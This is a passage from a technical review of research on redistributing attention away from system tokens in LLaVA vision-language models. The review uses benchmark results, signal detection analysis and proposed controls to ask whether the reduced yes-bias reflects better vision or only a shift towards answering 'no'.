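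| SugarCrepe (50%) | 57.5 / 58.0 / 62.8 | 15.2 / 16.0 / 25.9 | 92.0 / 91.6 / 85.7 |
| Winoground (50%) | 53.4 / 53.6 / 57.9 | 7.4 / 8.1 / 19.5 | 95.4 / 94.8 / 75.4 |

Redistributing attention from the system tokens lowered the yes-rate on all six sets and raised accuracy on every set except MME. Ablation changed almost nothing. On the five sets that improved, redistribution from the system tokens also beat all three comparison methods and redistribution from the text, which raised Winoground accuracy only to 55.0%.

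The improvement is large relative to the low starting scores. The Winoground percentages are consistent with 800 pairs of prompts, although the paper lists 5,664 prompts for this set. Assuming 800 pairs, redistribution raised the number of fully correct pairs from 59 to 156, but random guessing would get about 200. The HallusionBench score also stays below the 25% that guessing would give.

The paired scores for MME can't come from the same questions as the accuracy scores. If a model answers 79% of paired questions correctly, at most 42% of the pairs can contain an error, so paired accuracy must be at least 58%. The reported 30.8% is 40/130, and the other MME scores are also multiples of 1/130, so they probably come from a small subset.

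For the pairwise transfers, Chan and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Test set | Unedited | System to text | System to image | Text to image | Text to system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 83.7 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6 | 58.0 | 51.5 | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| MME | 79.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
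| Winoground | 53.4 | 58.4 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

On HallusionBench, shifting attention from system tokens to text tokens lowered the yes-rate from 89.8% to 39.1%, slightly below the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, and raised paired accuracy to 23.3%. This transfer was the best on four sets and tied for best on BEAF, but it was the worst on MME. The paper reports the unedited BEAF accuracy as both 83.74% and 82.38%, so small differences on that set mean little.

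On POPE, the standard test of object hallucination, redistributing system attention raised accuracy on the adversarial part from 82.2% to 85.1%, but lowered it slightly on the popular part and from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random part. Over all three parts, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.2%, but Image × 2.0, which only boosts attention to the image, did best at 87.7%.

### Does the model need its late system attention?

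The ablation results support the claim that late system attention is redundant. LLaVA-1.5 7B does not need the system tokens' contribution to head outputs in its last eight layers, at least for one-word answers.

Ablation hardly changes the yes-rate, so it is misleading to say that system attention itself causes the yes-bias. Redistribution must lower the yes-rate by amplifying the image and text contributions.

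An experimenter could test this directly by leaving the system contribution in place and enlarging only the remainder. In the notation of the earlier sections, the head's output would be

$$o' = A_S\,\bar v_S + \hat o$$

where $\hat o$ is the output after masking the system tokens. The weights would sum to more than one, and no system attention would be lost. If the yes-rate fell as far as it does under redistribution, the surplus on the system tokens would matter only as a brake on the rest. Since ablation does so little, this seems the likely outcome.

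Editing a trained model cannot establish the stronger causal claim that LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too often because its training produced large sinks. A model trained without sinks would have different weights throughout, and might still have learned the same bias from the same training questions.

### Unequal doses

The comparison between redistributing system attention and redistributing text attention is far from dose-matched.

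The deep-layer measurements in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, 85% for the system tokens and 472 times as much per token as for the image, allow a rough estimate. If about 35 tokens precede the 576 image tokens, the image's share is about 3%, which leaves 12% for the text. The resulting gains are approximate, since they come from averages across heads and layers:

| Edit | Image gain | Text gain |
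|---|---|---|
| System, proportional | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Text, proportional | 1.1 | 0 |
| System to image | 29 | 1 |
| Text to image | 5 | 0 |
| System to text | 1 | 8 |
| Text to system | 1 | 0 |

Given these figures, even if only image attention mattered, we would expect redistribution from the system tokens to do far better than redistribution from the text. We would also expect system-to-image to beat text-to-image, so neither result distinguishes between the hypotheses.

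The comparison methods have a similar problem. Image × 2.0 doubles image attention in selected heads, whereas redistribution probably multiplies it several times in all 256 heads of the last quarter. PAI should be stronger, but it is a weak representative of the image-centric view because it hardly changed the answers in Chan and colleagues' reimplementation. The Winoground yes-rate was almost unchanged at 95.3%, and POPE accuracy fell by 0.3 points, whereas the original PAI paper reported a gain of 1.4.

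Other comparisons in the same data are better controlled. Text-to-image and text-to-system transfers both remove all attention from the text tokens, but only text-to-image transfers give it to the image tokens. Their accuracies differ by about half a point at most, and on Winoground text-to-system was slightly ahead. Once the text attention was gone, increasing late image attention roughly fivefold made almost no difference to accuracy. Most of the benefit of text-to-image transfers seems to come from taking attention away from the text.

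Ablation, system-to-image and system-to-text all remove the system contribution, so comparing the other two with ablation isolates the effect of the added image or text attention. On HallusionBench, accuracy was 45.7% with ablation, 51.5% with system-to-image and 58.0% with system-to-text. On Winoground, the corresponding figures were 53.6%, 57.2% and 58.4%. A very large increase in image attention helps, but a proportionally smaller increase in text attention helps more. This is the study's best evidence against the view that only image attention is lacking.

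### What "insufficient" means

Chan and colleagues infer that image and text tokens get too little attention because giving them more raises the score. This follows from how they define a shortage, but it doesn't show that the model was missing information. The model answers "yes" too often on the test, so any change that made it answer "no" more often could raise the score.

The definition would also count system attention as both redundant and insufficient, because moving text attention to the system tokens raised accuracy on five of the six sets. This implies that the model should attend more to its system prompt, which is implausible. The improvement presumably comes from removing text attention, but that would mean the text has too much attention in this comparison and too little when system attention is moved to the text.

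When Chan and colleagues moved all late image attention to the system tokens, HallusionBench accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 45.4%, which suggests that the image attention was also redundant. Yet increasing it helped. They had not expected this and suggest that there may be subtler deficits. Both results can be true. If the image has 3% of the attention, deleting its contribution changes little, but multiplying it by 29 changes a great deal. An output with 29 times the usual image contribution may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

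A better test would measure the shortage without using the score. For example, an experimenter could train a simple classifier to tell from the vector at the last position whether a couch is present, then check whether redistribution makes the classifier more accurate. Chan and colleagues also recommend examining the model's internal states in this way, but to see how uncertain the model is on each kind of task.

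### Could the text be carrying the image?

The success of system-to-text transfers counts against an image-only view if attention to text means attention to language. But knockout experiments in *What's in the Image?* and elsewhere indicate that the question tokens already hold information from the image by layer 25. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) similarly concludes from attention weights that instruction tokens collect the relevant visual information early on. Image tokens received much of the attention in early layers, but in deeper layers over 80% went to instruction tokens, a category that probably includes the system prompt. A proponent of the image-centric view could therefore argue that system-to-text transfers amplify image information held in the text tokens.

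The MME results weaken this defence. If LLaVA's text vectors hold the gist of a picture, as InternVL2's do, amplifying them should help with MME, which has many questions about scenes and artworks. Instead, the system-to-text transfer lowered MME accuracy by 18 points, more than any other transfer. The edit may, however, do other damage that hides a benefit.

*Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence, from a model with unedited attention. It added an instruction to verify the answer before giving it. On POPE, this lowered the yes-rate by 5 to 9 points, while image attention fell in 29 of 32 layers and instruction tokens received between 38% and 60% of attention in the first 16 layers. A model can therefore answer "yes" less often while attending less to the image. However, the change in attention is only correlated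 with the lower yes-rate, and the wording of the instruction may have made the model cautious by itself.

### The account based on coarse representations

Chan and colleagues attribute the pattern across test sets to the kind of information each requires. In their view, attention to sinks encourages the model to blend image and text into coarse summaries, and too little attention to image and text keeps it from extracting details. A summary is enough to recognise a landmark or a film poster. When it isn't, as with two captions that differ only in word order, the model falls back on "yes". Ablation addresses only the blending, while redistribution also lets the model extract details, which would explain why only redistribution works.

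They developed this account after seeing different results on MME, then added POPE as a further test. POPE was a good choice because its three parts have the same format and the same proportion of questions whose correct answer is "yes", but only the adversarial part asks about absent objects chosen to suit the scene. Only that part improved, as the account implies.

But the tests also differ in how often the unedited model answers "yes". The table lists them in order of this rate minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

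| Test | Surplus of "yes" answers before the edit (points) | Change in accuracy after redistribution (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MME | −7.7 | −6.2 |
| POPE, random | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| POPE, popular | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| POPE, adversarial | +7.9 | +2.9 |
| BEAF | +10.6 | +4.7 |
| NaturalBench | +35.7 | +5.8 |
| SugarCrepe | +42.0 | +5.2 |
| Winoground | +45.4 | +4.5 |
| HallusionBench | +47.6 | +7.7 |

Redistributing attention helped wherever the surplus of "yes" answers was more than a few points and hurt wherever there was little or none. A general push towards "no", unrelated to detail, would produce the same pattern. Chan and colleagues cite the small gap between the yes-rate and the correct share on MME as evidence that the model's default behaviour suits coarse tasks. But that gap, which they give as 15% of the correct share, arises because the model says "yes" too rarely on MME, so there is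 no yes-bias to correct.

The two explanations make different predictions within MME, which also has questions about colours and the presence of objects. If detail is the deciding factor, redistribution should help with those questions even while it hurts on landmarks and films. If redistribution mainly pushes answers towards "no", the result should depend on how often the model says "yes" to each type of question.

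### Do sinks blend representations?

The theory of over-mixing does not support the idea that sinks encourage blending. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that at first seems more favourable, from text-only models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters. In the layers where the start token's vector becomes extremely long, sinks form and the set of all token vectors becomes compressed, with most of its variation along a few directions. Removing the first feed-forward update to the start token in Llama 3 8B eliminated the sinks and most of the compression. These middle layers also work best for tasks that need a summary of a whole text, such as comparing two passages by meaning.

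However, their measure of compression says little about whether other tokens become alike. Let $c$ be the squared length of the start token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. The share of the total squared length that lies along the main direction is at least

$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

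If $c$ is 100, this share is at least 99% even when $\alpha$ is zero and no other token points in the start token's direction. One very long vector can therefore make the whole set look compressed even though the image and text vectors remain as distinct as before.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues agree with Barbero and colleagues that sinks halt the mixing of information between tokens. They place the end of this phase at about 85% of a model's depth, or around layer 27 of 32, after which attention becomes more local and refines the prediction. If LLaVA-1.5 follows the same pattern, most of the layers that Chan and colleagues edited are in the refining phase, where coarse representations are a less natural explanation for the yes-bias.

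### The fall in image-text similarity

The more direct evidence for blending is a measurement of the cosine similarity between image and text vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Chan and colleagues predicted that removing late system attention would make image and text less similar. Redistribution lowered the average similarity on all seven test sets:

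| Test set | Unedited | After redistribution | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| HallusionBench | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.040 |
| MME | 0.136 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| NaturalBench | 0.135 | 0.092 | 0.043 |
| POPE | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| SugarCrepe | 0.136 | 0.092 | 0.044 |
| Winoground | 0.137 | 0.090 | 0.047 |

All the differences have p-values below 0.001. However, the tests treat each combination of layer and prompt as a separate observation, giving between 6,657 and 790,622 per set, so even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The size of the fall is more informative. On Winoground, it means that the angle between image and text vectors grew from about 82 to 85 degrees, so the vectors were already well separated before the fall.

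Similarity fell by almost the same amount on MME, where accuracy dropped by 6 points, as on Winoground, where accuracy rose by 4.5. The fall in similarity therefore doesn't predict whether the answers get better or worse, though this doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' account, in which accuracy on MME drops because the model loses useful coarse summaries. Similarity also wasn't higher on MME to begin with, so this measure provides no evidence that the model relies more on blended representations there.

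Removing a constant would also lower similarity. According to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), sinks in language models inject a shared direction into all token representations. Suppose that an image vector is $m + c$ and a text vector is $t + c$, where $c$ is the shared part, $m$ and $t$ have length 1, and all three are at right angles to one another. Then

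$$\cos(m + c,\; t + c) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{1 + \lVert c \rVert^2}$$

The similarity is 0.137 when the shared part has length 0.40, and 0.090 when it has length 0.31. Shortening the shared part by about a fifth would therefore reproduce the whole fall on Winoground without changing $m$ or $t$, the parts specific to the image and the text. Redistribution's other effect, lengthening $m$ and $t$, could also reproduce the fall. If they grow by 27% and the shared part stays at 0.40, the similarity again falls to 0.090.

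Measuring similarity after plain ablation would help separate these explanations. Ablation removes the shared contribution but hardly affects the yes-rate, so if similarity falls as much under ablation as under redistribution, the fall has little to do with the yes-bias. Chan and colleagues predict what happens when system attention is removed, which makes ablation the natural test, but they report similarity only for redistribution. Subtracting the average vector from every position before computing the cosine would be another check, because it removes most of any contribution the positions share.

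### Other models

Chan and colleagues repeated the main edits in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which has better training data and a higher image resolution, and in LLaVA-1.5 13B. They ran both kinds of transfer in all three LLaVA models on HallusionBench and SugarCrepe:

| Test set and model | Unedited | System, proportional | System to image | System to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 45.6 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 |
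| HallusionBench, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 47.6 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.9 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| SugarCrepe, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.5 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| SugarCrepe, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 61.9 | 64.6 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| SugarCrepe, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 74.4 | 74.6 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, proportional redistribution again improved results on every set except MME. But moving system attention to text no longer had an advantage over moving it to the image. On the four sets where these transfers helped, their scores were within about 0.2 points of each other. The best evidence against the image-centric hypothesis therefore comes mainly from one model. On BEAF, moving attention from text to image worked best, at 90.8%, while both transfers from the system tokens scored slightly below the unedited model's 89.9%.

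On MME, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. Always answering "no" would score 50%, so a bias towards "no" can't explain such a low score. Many outputs were probably neither "yes" nor "no", which would mean the edit had broken the model's ability to answer in the required form.

In the 13B model, proportional redistribution gave small gains on HallusionBench and SugarCrepe and small losses on the other datasets tested. It raised the yes-rate on three of the five datasets, including from 74.4% to 79.3% on Winoground. The pairwise transfers helped much more, adding about 10 points on HallusionBench and 6 on SugarCrepe. According to the caption above these results, transfers from the system tokens did worse than the unedited model, but the scores and the paper's text both show that they did better.

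It is strange that both pairwise transfers should help so much when the proportional one does not. If all three edits divide a group's new attention among its tokens by existing weight, then for the same inputs a head's output under proportional redistribution is an average of its outputs under the other two:

$$o_{\text{prop}} = w\,o_{\text{sys}\to\text{img}} + (1 - w)\,o_{\text{sys}\to\text{txt}}, \qquad w = \frac{A_{\text{img}}}{A_{\text{img}} + A_{\text{txt}}}$$

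The rest of the network isn't linear, so the mixture's accuracy doesn't have to lie between the accuracies at the two ends of the range. Still, a gain of 0.4 points for a mixture is surprising if both ends add 10. One possible reason is that the code for pairwise transfers divides the attention within a group differently, for instance in equal shares. Chan and colleagues have released code for their main interventions, and anyone building on the 13B result should check this first.

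In Qwen2-VL-7B, which comes from a different model family, proportional redistribution changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on every set. Accuracy went from 69.10% to 69.36% on HallusionBench and from 86.56% to 86.41% on MME, and did not change on Winoground. The text-to-image transfer lowered accuracy on all six sets, by as much as 4.4 points on SugarCrepe, so the model does respond to edits in these layers. Chan and colleagues suggest that training the image encoder and language model together may have led Qwen to allocate attention more efficiently.

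They also overstate how well these results support the system-mediated hypothesis across model families, calling the support compelling because redistributing system attention consistently did better than text-to-image transfers. According to the hypothesis, surplus system attention causes errors, but removing it from Qwen2-VL corrected almost none. The text-to-image result shows only that this model still needs to attend to the question in its last layers. Qwen2-VL may also have had less bias to correct, since it starts at 75% on Winoground, where LLaVA-1.5 7B scores 53%.

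### Replications and models without sinks

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the yes-bias result. The closest experiments edit a single sink and measure accuracy rather than the yes-rate.

The sink-only version of SHRINK is the closest equivalent to proportional redistribution. Besides the gain of 2.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision, Zhu and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on five test sets by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and lowered it by 0.3 for Gemma-3-4B. The benefit again varies greatly between models and is largest in a LLaVA model.

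Zhu and colleagues also ran ZeroTuning, an existing method that scales attention to the first token, in their experiments on BOS Summary. On POPE, with step-by-step reasoning, it changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.8 points in two Qwen and two Gemma models. The scaling factors ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so this was a much weaker intervention than removing all system attention, and some settings increased attention to the first token instead of reducing it.

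Zhang and colleagues ran nearly the reverse of Chan and colleagues' experiment by removing image sinks in four newer models. Most of the freed attention went to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on a test of small visual details changed by no more than three points. Extra attention on a system token is evidently harmless when it comes from tokens that contribute little. This fits the idea that harm depends on how much attention the informative tokens lose rather than on the sink's total.

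A model trained without sinks would provide a stronger test, but there appears to be no published study of the yes-bias in such a model. The closest is *Let ViT Speak* (2026), which describes a model trained on images and text with gated attention. A learned gate scales each token's attention output, so a head can add almost nothing without sending its attention to a sink. The gate reduced attention to the first token and strengthened attention from text to image in the deeper layers. The paper reports that without the gate, the model compressed visual information into a few sink tokens and lost spatial variety. This resembles Chan and colleagues' account of coarse representations, but the sinks in *Let ViT Speak* held visual information, which LLaVA's system tokens cannot. If two models differed only in whether they were trained with the gate, comparing their answers to the same yes/no questions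 would show whether sinks contribute to the yes-bias.

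## Telling better vision from a shift towards answering "no"

Chan and colleagues improved accuracy by redistributing system attention. The gains could come from better use of the image, a general shift towards answering "no", or both. The published scores are enough to estimate how much each contributed.

### What a model can score without looking

The correct answer to 550 of HallusionBench's 951 questions is "no", so a program that always prints "no" would score 57.8%. The best intervention on LLaVA-1.5 7B, the system-to-text transfer, scored 58.0%, or 552 correct answers. It beat the unedited model by 12 points but the program by only two questions. The best transfer in LLaVA-NeXT beat the program by five questions.

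The edited model was still using the picture, however. It answered "yes" to 39% of the questions, and blind guessing at that rate would score 51.7% on average. The unedited model answered "yes" much more often and scored only 2 points above blind guessing at its own rate.

Redistribution raised paired accuracy on Winoground from 7.4% to 19.5%, which is still below the 25% expected from coin flips. A blind guesser who says "yes" with probability $q$ gets both answers in a pair right with probability $q(1-q)$. At the edited model's yes-rate of 75%, that is 18.6%, so the rise is not in itself a sign of better vision.

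Accuracy and paired accuracy together also give the number of pairs in which the model got both answers wrong. If $R$ is the share of pairs with both right and $W$ the share with both wrong, then $R - W$ equals twice the accuracy minus one. Assuming 800 pairs, as before, this gives the following counts for Winoground:

| Answers to the pair | Unedited | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59 | 156 |
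| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Same answer to both | 736 | 614 |

The edited model gave different answers to the two prompts in a net 122 more pairs, and both answers were correct in 97 of these. That is about 80%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the model has some information about these pairs. Either the edit supplied this information, or the model already had it but answered "yes" to both prompts.

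### Hits and false alarms

A hit is a "yes" to a question whose correct answer is "yes", and a false alarm is a "yes" to a question whose correct answer is "no". Write $H$ and $F$ for the two rates, $a$ for accuracy and $y$ for the yes-rate. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of question,

$$a = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{H + F}{2}$$

Adding and subtracting these gives

$$H = y + a - \tfrac12, \qquad F = y - a + \tfrac12$$

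If the correct answer is "yes" for a share $p$ of the questions instead of half, the rates are

$$H = \frac{a + y - 1 + p}{2p}, \qquad F = \frac{y - a + 1 - p}{2(1-p)}$$

On Winoground, redistribution reduced the false alarms from 736 to 540, but it also reduced the hits (correct "yes" answers) from 790 to 666 out of 800.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say "yes". It assumes that each question gives the observer some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the observer says "yes" when this amount exceeds a threshold. In the standard version, the evidence follows one normal distribution when the correct answer is "yes" and another, with the same spread, when it is "no". The distance between their means, in units of the spread, is called d-prime, and the criterion $c$ is the position of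 the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A negative $c$ means the model is biased towards answering "yes". For the unedited model on Winoground, $z(H)$ is 2.24 and $z(F)$ is 1.41, so $d'$ is 0.84 and $c$ is −1.82.

A $d'$ of 0 means no discrimination. With a neutral threshold, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). That paper uses $d'$ for questions about whether two pictures show the same animal.

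Models that discriminate equally well can make very different errors. On a set of yes/no questions about videos, *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a $d'$ of 0.51, but their criteria were +0.08 and −0.70 respectively. Gemini answered "yes" to two thirds of the questions whose correct answer was "no". The criterion also matters for models that discriminate much better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) concluded that the criterion, not sensitivity, now limits the best models on that task. Anthropic's Fable 5 discriminated better than people did, but labelled so many real photographs as fake that its balanced score was no better than that of a person in their twenties.

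### Discrimination before and after redistribution

The figures in the table are calculated with these formulas from the accuracies and yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5 7B published by Chan and colleagues, who do not report $d'$. Each cell gives the value for the unedited model, then the value after proportional redistribution of system attention in the last eight layers.

| Test set | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | $d'$ |
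|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 98.8 / 83.3 | 92.0 / 67.5 | 0.84 / 0.51 |
| NaturalBench | 95.9 / 82.7 | 75.4 / 50.7 | 1.05 / 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 99.6 / 98.5 | 84.5 / 73.0 | 1.60 / 1.55 |
| MME | 71.3 / 51.8 | 13.3 / 6.1 | 1.67 / 1.59 |
| HallusionBench | 92.0 / 65.3 | 88.2 / 55.5 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| BEAF | 91.7 / 80.8 | 20.4 / 7.7 | 2.21 / 2.30 |
| POPE, adversarial | 90.1 / 80.6 | 25.7 / 10.4 | 1.94 / 2.12 |
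| POPE, popular | 90.1 / 80.7 | 14.1 / 5.1 | 2.36 / 2.50 |
| POPE, random | 90.1 / 80.7 | 9.3 / 3.3 | 2.61 / 2.70 |

The three parts of POPE ask about the same objects that are present in the images, and the calculation gives nearly identical hit rates for all three, as expected. The calculation works only if every output is "yes" or "no". For LLaVA-NeXT on MME after redistribution, it gives 132.5 hits and a hit rate below the false-alarm rate, which supports the suspicion that many of those outputs were neither.

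Hits and false alarms fell on every set, as they would if the model had simply become less likely to say "yes". The criterion rose sharply, from −1.82 to −0.71 on Winoground and from −1.21 to −0.48 on NaturalBench, while $d'$ changed little or fell. Redistribution raised accuracy by about 5 points each on Winoground, NaturalBench and SugarCrepe without any sign of better discrimination, so these gains seem to come mostly from a shift in the threshold for answering "yes".

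The changes in $d'$ are uncertain. If we treat all answers as independent, the drops on Winoground and NaturalBench and the rise on adversarial POPE are each about two standard errors. The change on SugarCrepe is well within the noise, because the unedited model missed only four of the 910 questions whose answer was "yes".

A better threshold alone could have raised accuracy more than the attention edits did. With the threshold at the midpoint, accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the unedited model, this gives 66% on Winoground, 70% on NaturalBench and 79% on SugarCrepe. The best attention edits reached 58.4%, 67.5% and 65.0%.

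Measures of bias alone can't show whether a model sees better or just answers "no" more often. *HallusionBench* (2023) proposed two such measures: the model's yes-rate minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and the share of wrong answers that are "yes". The system-to-text transfer reduced the first from 48 points to −3 and the second from 94% to 46%. Both new values suggest little bias, but the model got only two more questions right than it would have by always giving the same answer.

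### Two results that suggest better vision

On the adversarial part of POPE, $d'$ rose from 1.94 to 2.12, and accuracy reached 85.1%. The unedited model would have reached only 83.4% with a threshold at the midpoint. But both calculations assume that the evidence has the same spread for present and absent objects.

Data from Jayakumar and Thilak's *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) contradict this assumption. They ran a compressed version of LLaVA-1.5 7B on the same 3,000 questions and published the average gap between its "yes" and "no" scores for each kind of right and wrong answer. Combining these averages gives the gap a standard deviation of about 1.54 for present objects and 0.98 for absent ones. When the spreads are unequal, $d'$ depends on where the threshold is.

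They also tested a control that subtracts a fixed amount from every "yes" score. The hit rate fell from 78.3% to 72.5% and the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 6.1%. By the formula above, $d'$ rose from 1.95 to about 2.14, even though subtracting the same amount from every score adds no information about the pictures. Redistribution raised $d'$ by no more than this, so its gain may also come from a shift in the threshold.

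Another comparison favours redistribution. Jayakumar and Thilak's unedited model answered "yes" 45.2% of the time and was 83.1% accurate. With redistribution, Chan and colleagues' model answered "yes" almost as often, 45.5% of the time, but was 85.1% accurate. The higher accuracy could be a small real improvement or a result of differences in the prompt and the compression. Running the fixed subtraction in Chan and colleagues' own set-up would show which.

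The second result comes from LLaVA-1.5 13B, where the system-to-image transfer scored 61.3% on HallusionBench, 33 questions above the program that always says "no". The unedited model's $d'$ there was about 0.21, too low for any threshold to score above about 58%. Reaching 61.3% requires a $d'$ of at least 0.47 under the equal-spread assumption. However, the 33-question lead is about two standard errors, and the system-to-text transfer did almost as well. On SugarCrepe, moving the threshold alone could give the same model up to 77%, which is enough to account for its best score of 74.6%.

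### Questions without a "yes", and a pizza with strawberries

Chan and colleagues ran two checks of how specific the effect is to yes/no answers. NaturalBench also includes questions that ask the model to choose between options A and B, so a bias towards "yes" can't affect them directly. Redistribution hardly helped:

| NaturalBench questions | Accuracy (%) | Paired accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 60.2 / 66.0 | 21.6 / 34.6 |
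| A/B | 68.9 / 69.3 | 39.5 / 41.5 |

The paper gives the relative gain in A/B paired accuracy as 1.05% in its table and 1.01% in its text, but the gain calculated from its scores is about 5%. All three figures are far below the 60% gain for yes/no questions.

Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that surplus system attention is a cause specific to the yes-bias. But the result is hard to reconcile with their account of the mechanism. If redistribution gave the model access to finer details, those details should also help it choose between A and B. A change in how readily the model says "yes" would explain why they don't. The two sets of questions are not identical, so the comparison would be cleaner if the same questions appeared in both formats.

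The second check used Whoops!, a set of generated pictures that defy common sense. The model had to classify each scene as normal or not and explain why. For a pizza topped with strawberries, the unedited model answered "yes", then described the combination as not typical and the pizza as unconventional. After redistribution, it answered "no" and again described the topping as unusual and not typical. The unedited model had evidently already detected the oddity, and the edit changed the verdict.

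This also fits a change in the answer word, but it is only one example, and Chan and colleagues do not report how many of the changed answers kept the same explanation. "Normal" is vague enough that a person could defend either answer about the pizza.

### The same problem in contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time on a degraded input, such as a noisy picture, and subtracts a share of the second run's scores from the first's. PAI's image-free run is similar. The subtraction is meant to remove what the model would have output without a clear picture. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that on POPE the subtraction mostly pushes answers towards "yes", because the model tends to answer "no" when the picture is degraded.

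On the random part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 7B in their set-up said "yes" too rarely, on 39.2% of questions. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), the version with noisy pictures, raised the yes-rate to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. By the formulas above, $d'$ fell from 2.75 to 2.46. On adversarial questions about pictures from the GQA dataset, the yes-rate was already 54.0%. VCD raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

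Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that could not improve vision. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other forces a "yes" when the two answers are nearly tied. On the random part, the two methods scored 87.6% and 89.6%, so the second beat VCD.

They identified another source of spurious gains in studies that sample answers at random. Contrastive decoding includes a rule that discards improbable words. If the correct answer is "no" and the model gives it a probability of 91.2%, against 8.8% for "yes", sampling produces the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The rule discards "yes", so the model always answers "no". On the random GQA questions, the rule alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while full VCD reached 86.6%. On the adversarial questions, the rule accounted for 1.2 points of VCD's 1.3-point gain.

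In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a moved threshold between "yes" and "no" could explain the gains from contrastive decoding. They added the same constant to the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores on all 9,000 POPE questions. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, while the best of three contrastive methods reached 85.89%. They chose that constant on the test questions, which gave it a slight advantage. But they also replaced VCD's separate shift for each question with the average of those shifts, which needs no tuning, and accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%.

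They also checked whether VCD pushes false alarms further from "yes" than it pushes hits. In randomly chosen pairs of one false alarm and one hit, VCD pushed the false alarm further 52% of the time, barely better than chance. An artificial shift based on information in the model's hidden vectors did so 88% of the time, so the test could have detected a targeted correction.

The best accuracy with a constant, 86.86%, is almost exactly what Chan and colleagues measured for the unedited model. The two set-ups differ mainly in their threshold:

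| Unedited LLaVA-1.5 7B, all of POPE | Yes-rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 53.2 | 86.9 | 2.27 |
| Jayakumar and Thilak | 43.3 | 85.8 | 2.25 |
| Bendre and colleagues | 41.2 | 85.5 | 2.31 |

The unedited model's discrimination also varies between papers. *CAST* (2026), a method that steers attention to the image, reduced false alarms on random POPE from 197 to 83 and hits from 1,340 to 1,290, each out of 1,500. The implied rise in $d'$ from 2.36 to 2.68 suggests better vision, but the unedited model already has a $d'$ of 2.61 in Chan and colleagues' set-up and 2.75 in Yin and colleagues'.

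Even the scoring code can create a yes-bias. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a preceding space, and for the lower-case forms. Jayakumar and Thilak found that code comparing only the lower-case tokens without a space counts 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers on adversarial POPE as "yes", which raises the yes-rate from 45.2% to 76.0% for identical outputs. Recording the generated token for every question is an easy way to guard against this error.

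### Controls that would decide

No published experiment has applied these controls to the redistribution of system attention. An experimenter would run each one beside the real edit.

| Control | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|
| Add a constant to the "yes" score until the yes-rate matches that of the edited model | The edit only moved the threshold |
| Enlarge each head's output without changing its attention weights | The size of the output matters, not the distribution of attention |
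| Take the same attention mass from randomly chosen tokens | System tokens are not special |
| Pair each question with an unrelated picture but keep the original answer key | The gain does not depend on the picture |
| Hold the later layers' reaction to the edit fixed | Compensation by those layers does not explain the result |

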